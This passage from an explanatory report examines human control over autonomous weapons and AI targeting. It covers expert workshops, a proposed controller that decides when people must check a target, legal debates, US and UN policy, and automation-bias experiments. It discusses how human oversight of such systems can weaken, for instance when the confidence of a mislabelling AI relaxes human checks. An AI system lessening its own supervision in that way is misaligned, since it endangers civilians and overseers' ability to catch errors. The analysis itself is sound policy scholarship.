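The technical experts were also cautious because an enemy uses jamming, false signals and camouflage against weapons. Better software only partly solves this problem. The experts compared weapons with self-driving cars, which benefit from road signs and other surroundings that people design to help them.

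### Workshops on limits and decision support

UNIDIR's four options describe what a person does while the weapon is working. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC hosted a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019 that led to a broader list of ways to control a weapon. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) thank 29 speakers and participants by name, including Ekelhof and Richard Moyes, who has written for the campaign group Article 36.

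The report that followed starts from the problem that an autonomous weapon reacts to its surroundings. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control:

- **Limits on the weapon.** Users restrict its targets, tasks, effects, area and operating time, and include a way to deactivate it.
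- **Limits on the surroundings.** Users send it only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians away while it operates.
- **Human–machine interaction.** A person supervises the weapon and intervenes when necessary.

Only human–machine interaction corresponds to the four degrees of control. The other measures can make a large difference between two weapons that are both fully autonomous at the "engage" step. In an invented example, one weapon searches 4 square kilometres for ten minutes and another searches 100 square kilometres for six hours. If one lorry that looks like a launcher appears per 10 square kilometres per hour, the first weapon would encounter about 0.07 such lorries on average and the second would encounter 60. An expert could reasonably accept the first weapon and reject the second, even though both would be in the same cell of the table.

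Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law requires a user to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them, and that ethical concerns may demand tighter restrictions, especially on weapons that target people. The workshop's participants did not necessarily share these conclusions, which are therefore weaker evidence of expert opinion than UNIDIR's results.

The ICRC later worked with the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law and human rights, on the decision support systems that UNIDIR had left out. The participants in their two workshops were legal, military and technical experts, according to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*. The workshops led to a report by Anna Rosalie Greipl. The Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) presents it as a preliminary account of the risks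 and of possible safeguards in design and use. Like the Stockholm report, Greipl's report discusses themes from the workshops and does not record votes.

NATO examined human control in a workshop, HFM-322, and then in a research group. The group's study came out in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* reports that the study found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but differing views on what it means in practice. The group regards this control as part of a whole system of people and technology, not as a property that a weapon has or lacks.

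A NATO conference paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, suggests that some of the disagreement arises because the reasons for involving people vary between systems. These reasons include performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. Davidovic identified a similar source of disagreement.

These projects involved some of the same people, so their agreement is not entirely independent. Ekelhof attended the Stockholm workshop and co-wrote the framework behind UNIDIR's exercises. Neil Davison of the ICRC co-wrote the Stockholm report, contributed to Greipl's and took part in the AutoPractices project. Specialists in a small field meet often, which may partly explain their shared vocabulary.

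### Practices for the people who use AI

AutoPractices, a project led by the University of Southern Denmark with SIPRI's participation, asked experts what people should do to keep their influence over military AI. In *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, Nadibaidze (2025) collected proposals from 47 participants through open questions and interviews. The participants included lawyers, current and former military personnel, researchers, and people from industry and civil society. Two workshops followed, and the final toolkit, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), drew on 49 participants.

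The project defines human agency as the ability to understand and foresee what a system will do, decide on a suitable response in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. Under this definition, an operator lacks agency if they have an "abort" button but can't tell a launcher from a lorry on the screen.

The toolkit divides the life of an AI system into nine stages, from before development to retirement. Only operational command and tactical use overlap much with the targeting cycle. For these two stages, the participants proposed having several operators review targeting decisions, keeping records of the targeting process, and providing ways to slow down, override or switch off a system. Like UNIDIR's experts, they wanted more human intervention when the risk was higher.

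A second reviewer helps most if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose two operators each miss 20 percent of the software's wrong labels. Together they would miss only 4 percent if their errors were independent, but nearly 20 percent if both relied on the same confidence score.

Some of the proposals conflict with views from the UNIDIR exercises. Nadibaidze reports that AI should not reduce human decisions to a veto or nominal approval, while UNIDIR's legal experts thought control by veto could be acceptable in some circumstances. The two positions are compatible if the veto applies to a limited task, such as tracking the truck, and people still make the main decisions about the attack. The conflict over communications is more direct, because the AutoPractices proposals include a continuous connection between a system and its operators, which would rule out the weapons that some of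 UNIDIR's officers valued for working without one.

The proposals would also have people limit the speed of the process so that they have time to assess the output, and commanders can show what one participant called "tactical patience". Another participant would make an exception for extremely urgent cases, such as defence against a fast incoming threat. This exception doesn't clearly cover the launcher, which may leave but hasn't yet fired a missile.

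AutoPractices can't show how many experts support each practice, or which professions they belong to. The organisers withheld the breakdown by profession because participants might classify themselves differently. The project also assumed that human agency should be strengthened, so it was unlikely to find out how many experts would be content with less.

### A controller that decides when people must check

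AutoPractices leaves each armed force to decide how much intervention a given risk requires. Lowrance and colleagues, three researchers at the U.S. Army War College, propose software that would make this choice separately for every target. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for people to check at every step.

Suppose there are 1,000 targets a day and each check takes five minutes. If people check the detection, the choice of weapon and the risk assessment, then give the final authorization, the work takes about 333 hours a day, or 28 people working twelve-hour shifts without a break. If they give only the final authorization, seven people are enough. The number of targets and the time per check are invented to illustrate the labor the researchers hope to save.

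The controller has two main inputs: the AI's confidence in its output and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. A commander might turn the dial down in a city full of civilians, and up in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The controller then selects one of three procedures:

- **Maximum involvement.** People lead every step, and the process can't continue until they have verified any output from the AI.
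- **Moderate involvement.** The AI continues by itself unless its confidence or the risk assessment fails a strict threshold, in which case a person inspects the output.
- **Minimum involvement.** The AI carries out all the steps before the final authorization.

A human always makes the final decision to authorize an attack. Even with minimum involvement, a human is in the loop at the end of the "target" step, though the earlier steps run without approval.

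The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method for applying rules to categories that overlap. An ordinary rule might count 69 percent confidence as moderate and 70 percent as high, so a one-point difference would change the procedure. In fuzzy logic, a value near the boundary belongs partly to both categories, and the controller averages their rules.

For the truck near the town, suppose the AI is 75 percent confident it has found a launcher and the commander has set the risk tolerance dial to 25 out of 100. Under the programmer's categories, that confidence counts as 75 percent "high" and 25 percent "moderate", and the risk tolerance as 75 percent "low" and 25 percent "moderate". These numbers and the outcomes of the first three rules in the table are invented. For each rule, the controller multiplies the two matching percentages to find how strongly the rule applies, then multiplies the result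 by 0 if the rule calls for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum.

| AI confidence | Risk tolerance | Strength of rule | Involvement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.28 |
| High | Moderate | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 | Minimum (0) | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 | Maximum (1) | 0.19 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.03 |
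| **Total** | | **1** | | **0.50** |

In the researchers' example, a total below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum. The truck scores 0.50, so it gets the moderate procedure. If the strict threshold for identification is 90 percent, an analyst must look at the picture before the process continues.

If the commander now turns the dial to 50, which counts as fully "moderate", only two rules apply. The total falls to 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The truck therefore gets minimum human involvement, and the analyst no longer has to look at the picture, even though the information about the truck hasn't changed. As with NATO's matrix for urgent strikes, the commander may have made the decision hours before this target appeared.

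The two-input version also treats the risk to civilians very differently from how the experts in UNIDIR's exercises did. That risk affects the choice of procedure only if the commander remembers to turn the dial down near the town. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of collateral damage could be a third input, which would bring the design closer to what those experts wanted. The legal experts might still object, since many of them preferred that people make the assessment at the "target" step.

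A larger problem is that the AI's confidence can be wrong. The researchers point out that software trained on pictures of exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden targets in winter. If it labels a snow-covered timber lorry a launcher with 95 percent confidence, the controller may relax human checks on a target that needs them. The officer who gives the final authorization would then be the first person to examine the case, and perhaps the only one. If the software misses a real launcher, the case never reaches the controller, so analysts would also have to search some of the raw images.

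The controller is an untested design, and its inventors recommend experiments with the teams who would use it. They also suggest that an AI could eventually replace the fixed rules by learning from how often people correct its decisions. This would work only if people checked those decisions carefully, because an officer who approved everything would train the system to require less supervision.

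## Legal and ethical arguments about control at each stage

In UNIDIR's exercises, legal experts favoured a larger human role in the "target" step than technical and military experts did when civilians were at greater risk. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about the same problem in print, and much of their disagreement is about when somebody has to judge a target and whether a judgement made before launch still counts when the weapon strikes.

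### Control before launch

In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argues that control early in the cycle can be enough. On this view, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to spare civilians, but they can do so through either the weapon's own abilities or the way they use it. A weapon therefore need not be able to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. A drone that attacks every large vehicle it detects would be unlawful near a town but might be lawful inside a fenced missile base.

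Every attack reaches a point after which no human can influence its direct violent effects. Roorda calls the choice to go past that point the "central decision". A sniper makes it by pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, the decision comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for tanks and fires by itself, it comes at launch, before the platform has found a tank.

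Whoever makes the central decision has to consider at least five things:

- the situation at that moment
- how the weapon works and what effects it will have
- how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the force's own orders require

A person who still has doubts must postpone the attack or cancel it.

Autonomy makes the third item much harder. Suppose a commander sees on video that a valley contains no civilian vehicles, then fires a weapon that searches for launchers. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every two hours on average, the chance that none arrives is about 92 percent during a ten-minute search but only 5 percent during a six-hour search. Roorda's remedies include shorter missions, smaller areas, a cordon, advance warnings, and targets that don't resemble the civilian objects nearby. Roorda also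 expects that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because they find it harder to understand how it would respond to surprises.

Roorda argues that autonomous weapons leave people "out of the loop" only if the loop is defined very narrowly. By the time of launch, people have already set the goals, developed the targets and matched a weapon to them. Ekelhof similarly argues that target selection happens in several phases and often has no direct connection with a weapon, so the debate should be about "autonomous targeting" rather than autonomous weapons.

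This argument can support more caution as well as less. If control is spread over the whole cycle, a weapon that acts alone at the end may still be under control, but software that takes over the work of phase 2 may weaken control even if a human fires every shot. Ekelhof says the technology could give people a better understanding of the situation and so more control, or lead to an unacceptable loss of control if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

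### The reply about dynamic targeting

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, reject early control as a general rule in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). Limits set during planning work well if the surroundings stay roughly as planners expected, but they work badly in dynamic targeting, where the target appears during the operation, and near civilians, who may enter the area after launch.

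Roorda distinguishes specific targets, such as vehicle X at location Y, from targets that merely belong to an approved set, such as vehicles of a certain type. Staff have already developed and validated the specific targets, but they have to collect more information about a target from an approved set before attacking it. A weapon that searches for launchers by itself collects this information without them. People may have spent months on the decision to attack launchers, but none of that work was about the particular vehicle the weapon finds.

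Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that the required control should vary with the weapon and its use. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what | Nearest degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Direct control |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a human chooses | Human-in-the-loop |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Human-in-the-loop |
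| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can abort | Human-on-the-loop |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Full autonomy |

The division between levels 2 and 3 is useful because a person must compare targets to choose between them, but can approve a single target just by saying yes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that humans need enough control to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, be accountable for crimes, and make the decisions that affect people's lives, since only humans are moral agents. They would apply the stricter levels of control by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, and allow looser control only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception, since its targets are objects and a human would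 be too slow to approve each shot, but an attack on a truck near a town is not.

Safety is not the only reason for requiring a moral agent. Even a weapon that never made a mistake would kill people without a moral agent having decided about them, which many critics regard as an offence against human dignity. Roorda could answer that somebody did decide, at launch. That seems fair if the officer knew about the launcher and its crew, but less fair if the weapon found them hours later. Artillery crews also kill people they know nothing about, so critics need to explain why the machine makes this worse. The best explanation may be that, with artillery, someone at least chose where the shells would land.

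Roorda's safeguards meet part of the objection. Planners can avoid operations that lead to dynamic targeting, and they must hold back if they are unsure. The remaining disagreement is largely about who decides when planning has been good enough. Roorda leaves this to the person who launches the weapon, under existing law, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on it beforehand. Their rule would restrain a commander who is confident and wrong, but it depends on an agreement that states haven't reached.

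### When attackers must verify a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that selection is a process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates step by step, whereas both sides of this dispute speak of a moment when somebody or something selects the target. An autonomous weapon usually performs only the last steps, such as matching what its sensors detect against a stored profile. Because people chose the category of target, built the profile and decided how close the match must be, even a truly autonomous weapon does not fully automate identification or selection.

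Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, divides verification into four parts. Attackers gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, classify the target under the law, and *individuate* it, which means confirming that what they are about to hit is what they classified.

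Individuation cannot happen until there is a particular target. Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not show whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. Military manuals support this reading. Norway's requires a planned attack to locate "the right person", and the American manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target.

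The table compares the F-16 mission described earlier with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a match.

| Part of verification | F-16 bombing a chosen compound | Harpy searching for radars |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Intelligence staff, before take-off | Weapon detects signals |
| Assess reliability | Staff check the intelligence | Weapon compares the signal with a library that people compiled |
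| Classify in law | Validation board | People, for hostile radars as a category |
| Individuate | Staff fix the compound's coordinates | Weapon picks the radar it attacks |

The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, leaves more of the targeting to the machine, and in one mode it recognises types of target by their appearance. A signal from a known air-defence radar is strong evidence of a military objective, but a long shape under some trees is much weaker. Two weapons can therefore rank equally on the scale of control and differ greatly in how well they verify a target.

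Other duties raise the same problem. Nobody can weigh the harm to the town against the military advantage without knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. Sari concludes that people who delegate target selection to a weapon cannot fully carry out these duties when they activate it.

In a 2026 position paper, the ICRC takes the opposite view, that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines. Since an autonomous weapon acts without human input after activation, its users must be satisfied when they activate it that every strike it might make will be lawful, over the whole area and period of its use. This test is demanding, because even small chances of error add up. If a weapon might make 20 strikes, each with an independent 98 percent chance of hitting a lawful target, the chance that all 20 targets are lawful is only 67 percent.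 The ICRC therefore proposes strict limits on targets, duration, area and circumstances.

The Lieber Institute article raises three objections. First, verification doesn't divide neatly into technical tasks for machines and legal ones for humans, because matching a signal to a profile is already part of what the law requires. Second, there is no specific target to classify at activation. Third, the ICRC itself accepts that attackers must keep gathering and analysing information during an attack where feasible. Only the weapon can do this once it is operating on its own. If humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, but the ICRC would prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

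The point about timing seems right, but it is less clear that a machine's match can count as part of a legal assessment. The ICRC could reply that the weapon only carries out a human determination, such as "anything that sends this signal from this valley tonight is a lawful target". This reply works for hostile radars, but "anything shaped like this" would be a reckless determination to make about trucks near a town. Whether later human checks are "feasible" also depends partly on the attacker's choice of weapon. An attacker who chooses one with no communication link has made those checks impossible, and should perhaps have to justify that choice.

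Sari sees three ways to deal with duties that arise after activation. For a drone that has found the truck by itself, they would look like this:

- **Ask a human.** The drone sends its pictures to an officer, who makes the legal assessments. Sari calls this "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the cycle.
- **Leave it to the machine.** The drone weighs the harm to the town itself. Sari reports wide agreement that such value judgements are beyond current systems.
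- **Break off.** The drone leaves whenever an attack would raise a duty it cannot fulfil. This demands the least of the technology, but the drone would have to leave even if the only expected harm was damage to a barn.

"Self-defeating" is too strong, because a drone that finds the launcher on its own and then requests approval still saves people the search. But if the enemy is jamming the link, the drone can't get approval, and only the other two options remain.

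### Consequences for the UN negotiating text

Sari's analysis was timed for the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's chair keeps a "rolling text", a draft that changes during the talks. The June 2026 version describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator intervening. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December.

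The Lieber Institute article recommends dropping the word "identify" again and treating identification as part of selection. With three separate verbs, a state could argue that its weapon isn't autonomous because a human made some token contribution to one of them. The article also recommends keeping subparagraph 1A, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if people chose only the type of target. This would cover a weapon that attacks any launcher in a valley, but not one that homes in on a truck an officer has picked.

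Paragraph 12A is more contentious. It puts these weapons under a responsible chain of command and calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human must be accountable for the assessment, no matter who or what performs each part, or that a human must perform all of it, as the ICRC believes. Sari accepts only the first meaning because the second would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, even though the text is meant to regulate some of them.

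Under the first reading, software could estimate the harm to the town at the "target" step, as long as an officer answered for the result. Under the second, an officer would have to make the assessment, which is closer to what UNIDIR's legal experts preferred.

The draft also requires human judgement and control appropriate to the circumstances, which several delegations complain is vague. Sari would rather leave the standard undefined than adopt a poor definition. States would then have to supply the detail themselves, roughly as they must now.

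### Weapons that nobody supervises

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood defends a more permissive position, that weapons can be permissible even when they are off the loop. An argument for this conclusion needs about four premises:

1. Attackers act properly if they take enough care and can reasonably expect a lawful result. No rule requires a human to approve the attack at the last moment.
2. For some weapons in some places, a person can know enough at launch to expect such a result.
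3. In those cases, supervision would add little protection.
4. Somebody is still answerable for what the weapon does.

Roorda would accept the first premise, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not, because they think other things matter besides care and accuracy. The second premise is plausible for a munition that searches for naval radars in an empty sea, but much less plausible for one that searches for trucks.

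The third premise depends on what a supervisor could see and do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, says that drones and other uncrewed systems share one critical weakness: they depend on a continuous link to an operator. Once jamming cuts that link, a supervisor cannot protect anyone. But if the link works and the truck is near houses, a person watching might notice a school bus that the software ignored. Together, the second and third premises permit a fairly small class of attacks.

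The standard objection is to the fourth premise. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, because its designers may have warned that it could make mistakes, its commander did not choose the victim, and a machine cannot be punished. If a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, using such a weapon is wrong. Wood replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps* (2023) that critics present such responsibility gaps as a problem for all autonomous weapons, although these systems vary widely.

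Three hypothetical cases show how far this reply holds. In each, an officer sends out a drone to find launchers, and the drone kills civilians in a lorry.

In the first case, the officer knew that the road through the valley was busy. The officer was reckless, so there is no responsibility gap. In the second, the officer had closed the road and used a well-tested drone, but a lorry got past the cordon and looked almost exactly like a launcher. Perhaps nobody is to blame for this accident, but blameless accidents happen with every weapon, as when a guided bomb has an undetectable fault and hits a house.

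In the third case, a software update had changed how the drone recognises launchers, and nobody told the officer. The officer couldn't have foreseen the mistake, and the programmers didn't know where the drone would fly. The deaths were avoidable, yet each person has a decent excuse. Here Sparrow's objection succeeds unless somebody had a duty to test the update and explain it. The fourth premise is therefore better understood as a condition an armed force must meet before using the weapon.

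The excuse that nobody could have known is also weaker when a force launches many such drones. If it launches 1,000 and 2 percent attack the wrong vehicle, no officer can predict which 20 will do so, but whoever approved the programme knew to expect about 20 such errors. Moral responsibility then falls more on senior officials than on the officer who launched a particular drone.

Individuals may escape criminal liability because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, but that doesn't put an individual on trial. Roorda replies that this concern isn't unique to autonomous weapons and is better addressed through criminal law, the jurisdiction of international courts and greater transparency.

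### Five elements of meaningful control

None of these arguments helps a commander much in judging a particular arrangement. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik tried to offer such help in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which combines earlier proposals into five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability.

The table classifies human control at two stages. In target development, software nominates sites and a validation board approves them, so control is human-in-the-loop. At the "engage" step, an officer sends a drone into a small, closed valley for ten minutes with no communication link, so the drone operates with full autonomy.

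| Element | What people need | Target development, human-in-the-loop | "Engage" step, full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | To understand the system and the situation | Doubtful if the board sees only a score for each site | Good if the officer knows how the drone recognises launchers and has just watched the valley |
| Weaponeering | To choose a suitable weapon and settings | Comes later, though the board can attach conditions | Good if the officer set the target profile and chose a small warhead |
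| Context control | To limit where, when and around whom the weapon operates | Comes mostly later, though the board can restrict a site | Good, because the valley is small and closed |
| Prediction | To foresee the effects | Poor, since nobody has planned the attack yet | Good if few other large vehicles are nearby |
| Accountability | To be able to answer for the result | Clear on paper, but weak if the board had no real basis for refusing | Clear, because one officer chose to launch |

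Suppose the board has 300 nominations to review in five hours, or one minute for each site. A human approves every one, but the board may still have less meaningful control than the officer has over the drone. If the officer reopens the road and lets the drone search for six hours, the officer has much less control over the context and is much less able to predict what the drone will do. The arrangement would still be labeled "full autonomy" despite this change.

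A longer meeting wouldn't be enough, because the board would still need to know how the software chose the sites. The order of the stages also matters, because if the board lets an ordinary depot onto the list, the attack will hit the wrong place even if specialists in phase 3 choose a suitable weapon and predict its effects accurately.

Kwik's five elements don't specify how much awareness is enough, so two lawyers could apply them to the same drone and reach different conclusions. They also suit weapons better than decision support, because two of them hardly apply until someone is considering a specific weapon.

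### Criticism of "the loop" and "meaningful"

Some critics in 2026 argue that people look for the human in the loop in the wrong place. CSIS points out that software now combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, and expects it eventually to make decisions along the whole chain from detection to attack. Suppose such a program sends 12 drones after 12 trucks, and a pilot steers each drone and triggers its attack. Every drone has a human in the loop, but perhaps nobody has reviewed the choice of trucks.

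CSIS would therefore count the software itself as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some of what Blanchard and Bruun call decision support would then count as an autonomous weapon. The program with 12 pilots would not, because the pilots still have to act. A wider definition of autonomous weapons doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the targets.

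The Lieber Institute article criticises "meaningful human control" as an abstraction that frames the problem but offers little help with compliance in concrete cases. It expects rules based on the current division of labour between operators and machines to become outdated quickly, because armed forces may later give machines tasks that operators perform now.

One alternative is to speak of command rather than control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses algorithmic targeting in terms of command responsibility, and paragraph 12A of the UN draft refers to a chain of command. One advantage is that commanders are present in every phase of the cycle, including those in which no weapon is involved. They don't have to watch each shot, but they are expected to know what their forces can do, give clear orders, stop an operation that goes wrong and investigate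 afterwards. Another is that the commander can still be identified when a weapon has lost contact with its operators.

But command responsibility has a narrower meaning in criminal law. It makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't directly apply. An officer who launched it would have to be held liable as the attacker, which again raises the problem of intent and knowledge. Requiring a commander also wouldn't by itself prevent staff from approving targets too hastily, since every army already has commanders. To improve on "meaningful control", a standard based on command would have to specify what a commander must know and be able to do, probably with something like Kwik's list.

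### National rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. This is close to Roorda's position.

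The U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them, but developers have to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Before the directive was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

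The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, and a semi-autonomous one as a weapon that engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. That wording leaves some room for argument, because an officer might call all the launchers in one valley a specific group. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions instead of replacing them, and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

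On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) had objected that the short deadline left little time to analyse the risks, and had asked how the new rules would prevent attacks on American troops.

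*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting the bill on 10 June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

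A strict reading of these conditions would make human-on-the-loop the minimum at the "engage" step. A munition that loses contact after launch could hardly meet them, and it might destroy its own records when it explodes. The House bill is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House passed its version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's that month in protest over the war with Iran. The Senate bill had not advanced further when Congress adjourned at the end of September.

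A rule also works only if people apply it. In October, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. A right to intervene is of little use if nobody monitors the system. The sample was too small to represent all the projects, however, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage.

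Britain and NATO word the requirement for human control differently. The Cove quotes a British military publication from November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight". Wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

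The choice of noun could matter. An officer can exercise "judgement" before launch and then lose contact with the weapon, but "oversight" suggests that somebody is still watching. None of these phrases specifies a stage of targeting, so a government could apply any of them strictly to attacks and loosely to the software that proposes targets, or the other way round.

### The UN talks of November 2026

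The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. After a night of argument over a few words, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of the year.

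The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument. It can also recommend whether that instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding text was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

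Most governments wanted more. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the conference, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

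The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. This favours vague wording, and phrases such as "context-appropriate" may persist largely because each delegation can read its own policy into them. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. States could adopt a stricter text there, perhaps with a list of exceptions like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and several of the largest arms producers would probably stay out.

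## How human control works in practice

Most experts in the surveys, interviews and exercises wanted a person to approve an attack, or at least supervise it. This protects the driver of a misidentified truck only if the person notices the mistake and acts on it. People can fail to do so because of automation bias or its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, which leads them to reject correct advice even when they have good reason to think the machine is reliable. Researchers have measured both in experiments. Recent wars offer evidence of how approval and supervision work under pressure, though much of it is disputed or comes from anonymous sources.

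### Experiments with aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft with part of each hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

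Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little are overconfident about it, and people who know a lot rely on it more appropriately. If so, a short introductory course could make some operators trust AI too readily.

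But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, ignored good advice, or both. Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of 5 during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser with training.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and analysed responses to right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the answer, cadets had an 8.3 percent predicted chance of following wrong AI advice, against 18.2 percent for the comparison group. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, AI background and practice scores. The cadets also changed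 their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers.

The comparison suggests that automation bias is stronger in some people than in others. It doesn't prove that military training caused the difference, since the public had taken the test three years earlier and the cadets may have differed in other ways.

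The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. That probably overstates aversion, because the total seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The paper counts 516 trials, and 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice.

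If the advice was right in half of the 516 trials and 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were correct, as in practice, then cadets started with a wrong answer in roughly 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice. They corrected 29 of these, so they would have kept a wrong answer about half the time. They would have given up a right answer in about 10 percent of cases. By this rough correction, aversion is still the more common failing, but in about 30 trials instead of the 229 in the paper.

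Both experiments probably overstate how well people would do at approving targets, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer working through a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one.

### Experiments with strike decisions

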